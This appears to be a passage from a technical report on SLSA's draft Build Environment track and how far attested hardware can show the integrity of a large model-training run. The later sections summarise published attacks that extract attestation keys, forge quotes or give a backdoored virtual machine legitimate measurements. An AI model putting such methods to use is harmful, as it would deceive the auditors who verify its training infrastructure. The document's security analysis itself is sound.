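SLSA's maintainers are drafting a Build Environment (BuildEnv) track to close this gap. The idea goes back to *Workstream* (chkimes, 2023), a GitHub discussion about using the security features of modern processors to protect builds. Mark Lodato, a member of the SLSA project, wrote there that Build L3 means trusting hundreds or thousands of employees, along with software and hardware with privileged access. Lodato saw hardware checks and reproducible builds as two ways to reduce that number, and wanted one level to cover both. chkimes added that hardware checks would cost companies with private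 code less than repeating their builds on other platforms.

### Measurements, quotes and protected memory

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of some part of a machine's software or state, such as the core of its operating system. A reference value is the measurement that part should have. To check a machine remotely, a verifier requests a quote, which is a signed list of measurements, and compares them with the reference values. The verifier can send a random number for the machine to include in the quote, so that an intruder cannot reuse an old quote.

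When a machine boots, small programs load larger ones in sequence, and each program can measure the next before starting it. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a kind of security chip, stores these measurements and signs a report of them, called a quote, which reveals whether the operating system has been tampered with. A virtual machine uses a virtual TPM, emulated by the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a physical server. Secure Boot also stops the machine from running a tampered operating system, because each program checks the next one's signature and refuses to start it if the check fails.

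A virtual TPM is only as trustworthy as its hypervisor. Trusted execution environments reduce this dependence. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP run a "confidential" virtual machine in memory encrypted with a key the hypervisor does not have. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) explains how Intel's version produces a quote. The hypervisor creates the virtual machine, but an Intel module measures it, and the processor protects the measurements from alteration. A separate protected program then signs them with a key Intel has certified.

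One contributor to chkimes' discussion objected to the phrase "hardware attested" because the part that signs is usually the vendor's software. Anyone who accepts the attestation quote is trusting the vendor's design and the vendor's protection of the keys.

### One environment, from image to build

Suppose the service that builds the date library adopts BuildEnv. It first creates a build image, the template for its virtual machines. The image is an artifact with its own SLSA provenance. The service boots a machine from the image and adds it to a pool of machines ready for work. Inside the machine, a program called the build agent waits for instructions. When the volunteer pushes the tag "v2.4", the service sends the build to this machine, and the agent runs the volunteer's script.

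| Stage | BuildEnv L1 | BuildEnv L2 adds | BuildEnv L3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image creation | The image's producer supplies Build L2 provenance | Build L3 provenance and signed reference values | Nothing |
| Before boot | The platform verifies the image's provenance | Nothing | Nothing |
| Boot | Nothing | The hypervisor measures the new machine and supplies a signed quote | Trusted hardware signs a quote that also covers the hypervisor |
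| Admission to the pool | Nothing | The control plane compares the quote with the reference values | The control plane can check the hypervisor's measurements too |
| Dispatch | Nothing | The build agent signs a statement tying the quote to this build's ID | The statement also covers the hypervisor or hardware evidence |
| Execution | Nothing | Nothing | Encrypted memory, if the platform uses a trusted execution environment |

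L1 protects against someone who alters the image in a shared registry. It doesn't protect against someone who interferes after the platform has checked the image, for example by changing the machine's boot firmware. The L2 quote is meant to reveal such interference. An intruder who controls the hypervisor could falsify an L2 quote, so L3 moves the signature into hardware.

At L1, the service must still trust the whole platform, including any cloud provider whose machines it rents. GitHub's build machines, for example, run on Microsoft's Azure cloud. At L2, the service must still trust the cloud provider's hypervisor and the people who can change it. L3 replaces most of that trust with trust in the chip's manufacturer.

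All three levels rely on the control plane and the build agent, because these components check and report the evidence. The levels also rely on the software in the image and on anything the build installs. An infected packaging tool could therefore run in a BuildEnv L3 environment without affecting any quote.

A platform needs Build L2 before it can claim BuildEnv L1, and Build L3 before it can claim BuildEnv L2 or L3. A company therefore could not use confidential hardware to make up for a cache that any job can poison.

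### The published draft and the proposed revision

Two main versions of the text circulated in 2026. The first, SLSA's *Build Environment track*, was on SLSA's website in February but is older than that, since SLSA had published the same level names by March 2025. The second is a revision that contributors had proposed by April.

| | Published draft | Proposed revision |
|---|---|---|
| Name of L2 | Attested build environment instantiation | Attested build environment setup |
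| Name of L3 | Hardware-attested build environment | Hardware-attested build environment execution |
| Checks at L2 | The control plane verifies the quote before dispatch | The control plane verifies the quote before admission, then the link to the build ID before dispatch |
| Parts to measure | Bootloader, operating system kernel, build agent and root filesystem | Each platform decides |
| Results of the checks | Separate signed statements | At L3, the build's provenance must include them |
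| Distributed builds | A heading with only "TODO" under it | No heading |

The separate admission step suits platforms that boot machines long before anyone needs them. Putting the results in the provenance would also save consumers from having to find the environment's records separately.

The most important change concerns L3. The published draft promises evidence of "continuous integrity of the build environment for the whole lifetime", but its detailed requirements cover only the boot process and dispatch, and require no checks while the build runs. The revision claims only that the environment started from the expected image and is running on genuine hardware that supports memory encryption and integrity checks. This is closer to what the requirements can deliver, although the level's new name includes "execution", which suggests a broader claim.

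Even the weaker claim may be too strong for some platforms. The revision strongly recommends a trusted execution environment at L3 but also accepts a TPM, which can sign measurements but does not encrypt the machine's memory. A verifier would have to find out which one a platform used.

The published draft is safer to treat as current. In late April 2026, a separate proposal to reorganize SLSA's *Build Environment Track* still contained the older level names and the older claim about L3. There was no public sign by late November that the revision had replaced the published text. On 25 November, SLSA still listed the track as a draft whose requirements were "subject to significant change".

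### A thousand machines in one environment

Both versions require a hosted platform and leave bare-metal environments for a possible later version. If the example run's nodes are physical servers, the company could bring them within the draft's scope by running one large virtual machine on each node, with direct access to all eight accelerators. It would probably need to do this for L3 anyway, since the published draft calls for L3 builds to run in confidential virtual machines.

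Neither version explains how to handle a build that runs on many machines. Each of the example run's nodes boots separately and needs its own quote. The number of quotes depends on what the company counts as a build:

- If the whole run is one build, the company needs 1,040 quotes, one for each original node and each of the 40 replacements.
- If the run is three builds, with all the nodes set up again at each deliberate restart, it needs 3,040.
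- If each launch is a build, it needs 101,000.

Software could check even the largest of these numbers, but it matters more that the company checks every node. A summary stating that 999 of 1,000 nodes passed would give little assurance, since the remaining node could still corrupt the weights.

### Why boot evidence grows stale

A quote from boot describes how a machine started. In the example run, the attestation for a node that never fails would still be based on day 1 measurements on day 60, and those would not show any changes an on-call engineer or an intruder had since made to its software.

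A new quote from the same node on day 30 would normally contain the same boot measurements, because they date from the last boot. It could reveal that the node had restarted with different software in the meantime, but not that someone had changed the software in memory.

The company has to reboot a node to get new evidence about the software on it. Faults restart the training job about every 14 hours, but restarting the job doesn't necessarily reboot the machines. If the company set a maximum age of seven days for each environment and rebooted each node at the first fault after it reached that age, no boot measurement would be much more than a week old.

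If a replacement node joins on day 41, the company could proceed as follows:

1. The control plane verifies the image's provenance and boots the node from it.
2. The control plane sends a random number, and the node returns signed evidence for its processor and each of its eight accelerators.
3. The control plane compares the evidence with the reference values.
4. The build agent signs a statement tying the node to the example run's build ID.
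5. The control plane gives the node its workload identity and lets it load the latest checkpoint.

*C8s* (2026), a design for confidential Kubernetes clusters, handles the second and third steps together by putting the accelerator's evidence in the node's combined report. The company also has to keep its reference values up to date. If it patched the image on day 20, the replacement would have different measurements from the original nodes, and an auditor would need both sets of values and the date of the change.

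The remaining nodes must also verify that they are exchanging data with the machine that passed the check. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection from a genuine protected machine to a compromised one without the client detecting it. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. If a training cluster used the same kind of connection, a machine that had never passed a check might be able to contribute to the weights.

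Both versions of the track mention a possible L4, which would add "hardware-attested runtime integrity checking during a build", but neither gives a design. One approach would be to measure each program as it loads and sign the growing list every hour, along with the checkpoint. This could expose a program installed on day 30. Checking the contents of memory would be much harder, because the weights change at every step and nobody has a reference value for them.

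### Confidential computing on accelerators

Encrypting the CPU's memory doesn't protect training if the accelerators are outside the trust boundary. NVIDIA's H100 and later GPUs have a confidential mode in which the GPU shields its memory from the host, encrypts traffic between itself and the CPU, and signs evidence about its configuration.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much this mode slows jobs by running each one with the protection on and off on the same server with eight B200 GPUs. Training a model with 41 billion weights took 13% longer per step in a common 16-bit number format and 24% longer in an 8-bit format. A tuned mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each piece of text, took 11% longer. The whole slowdown came from encrypting the traffic between the GPUs, not from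 the calculations themselves.

At 11% to 13% overhead, the example run would take about seven or eight extra days and cost another $3.2 million to $3.7 million. These figures are probably too low for a real cluster, because Asad and Grunseid tested only one server. Training clusters normally let network cards read and write GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this. Data for another node has to pass through both nodes' processors over an encrypted channel, which carried about 10 gigabytes per second per GPU in their tests. Asad and Grunseid also did not measure the time needed to start and attest the machines. Confidential mode disables GPU profiling tools too, which could make it harder for on-call engineers to find out why a run has slowed.

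Newer hardware extends the protected area. NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across its entire Vera Rubin NVL72, a 72-GPU rack, and StorageReview (2026) calls it the first system to do this for an entire rack. Partners were due to start selling it in the second half of 2026, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). The example run's 8,000 accelerators would need 112 such racks, so the company would still have to protect the traffic between them.

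A company with older accelerators could use a trusted execution environment on a CPU to check the accelerators' calculations. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes this approach for a form of privacy-preserving training. Ordinary GPUs do the heavy calculations, and the trusted environment repeats a random sample of them. The paper calls full-scale training inside a CPU's trusted environment "often impractical". Checking only a sample could easily miss a single altered step.

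### Attacks on the trusted hardware

BuildEnv L3 does not cover physical attacks or side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from effects such as timing or leftover data in a processor. Researchers published several attacks of both kinds in 2025 and 2026.

The TEE.fail attack, reported in October 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025), uses a device that observes traffic between a server's processor and its memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe building one for under $1,000 and extracting signing keys from fully updated Intel machines, which let them sign false attestation quotes. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation evidence as their own, so that work on an unprotected GPU appeared to be protected. Intel told them it could not fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

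*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) described a device with $159 worth of parts that someone can install in minutes. It makes the processor read old data from memory as if it were current. On Intel machines, the researchers used it to give a backdoored virtual machine the measurements of a legitimate one.

Other attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) shows that a malicious hypervisor could read and change the memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines and forge valid reports about them. *SKYFALL* is a side-channel attack that lets privileged software on the host recover data from these machines. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covered both in November. *Mior* is more serious for BuildEnv, because L3 is supposed to work even when the hypervisor is malicious.

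A long training run is more likely than a short one to be in progress when researchers disclose a new attack. If the company learned on day 20 that intruders could forge its machines' quotes, it would have to decide whether to keep trusting the evidence from the first 20 days.

Physical attacks matter most when outsiders don't trust the company. If the company owns the cluster, its technicians can open the servers, so a dishonest company could extract a key and sign any quotes it liked. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators now verify that a machine is in a secure data center, or accept only specific processors known to be in one. Outsiders would then have to trust whoever guards the building, which helps only if the guard is independent of the company. Hardware evidence is more convincing when the threat is a remote intruder or a cloud provider's rogue administrator, provided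 the hardware has no flaw like the one in *Mior*.

### What the hardware can show about a training job

An ordinary quote identifies the software a machine started, but not the data or the resulting model. In the design by Chantasantitam and colleagues, software inside the confidential virtual machine also measures the job's inputs, operation and outputs, so the quote covers them too. *Atlas* uses trusted hardware for a similar purpose.

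Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, and training usually reads them in random order. PAL\*M therefore measures each record as the job reads it and combines the results with a hash that does not depend on the order. A verifier can then check that the job read the approved records, even if the files were on untrusted storage. A cluster scheduler can't establish this by itself. But the hash would not change if someone moved all the code examples to the end of training.

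The prototype combines Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100 and adds less than 11% to the running time of common operations, apparently in addition to the overhead of confidential computing itself. It is more relevant to fine-tuning than to the example run, which would require combining evidence from 1,000 nodes.

Marcela Melara, who helps lead the BuildEnv work, warned in chkimes' discussion that hardware attestations cover a platform's integrity but not an application's behavior. The table applies this distinction to the example run, assuming nobody has forged the quotes.

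| Claim | What attested hardware can show |
|---|---|
| Every node started from the approved image | Yes, if the company checks all 1,040 nodes |
| Nobody changed the software on a node between day 1 and day 30 | Only in part. Memory protection keeps the host out, but not an intruder who is already inside the virtual machine |
| The job read only approved data | Yes, if the attested software measures every record and can't take in data by another route |
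| The released weights came from this code and data | Yes for a small job like those PAL\*M covers, but a large run would also need evidence linking all its nodes and launches |
| The data contains no poisoned pages | No |
| The company did not train a second version and keep it secret | No |
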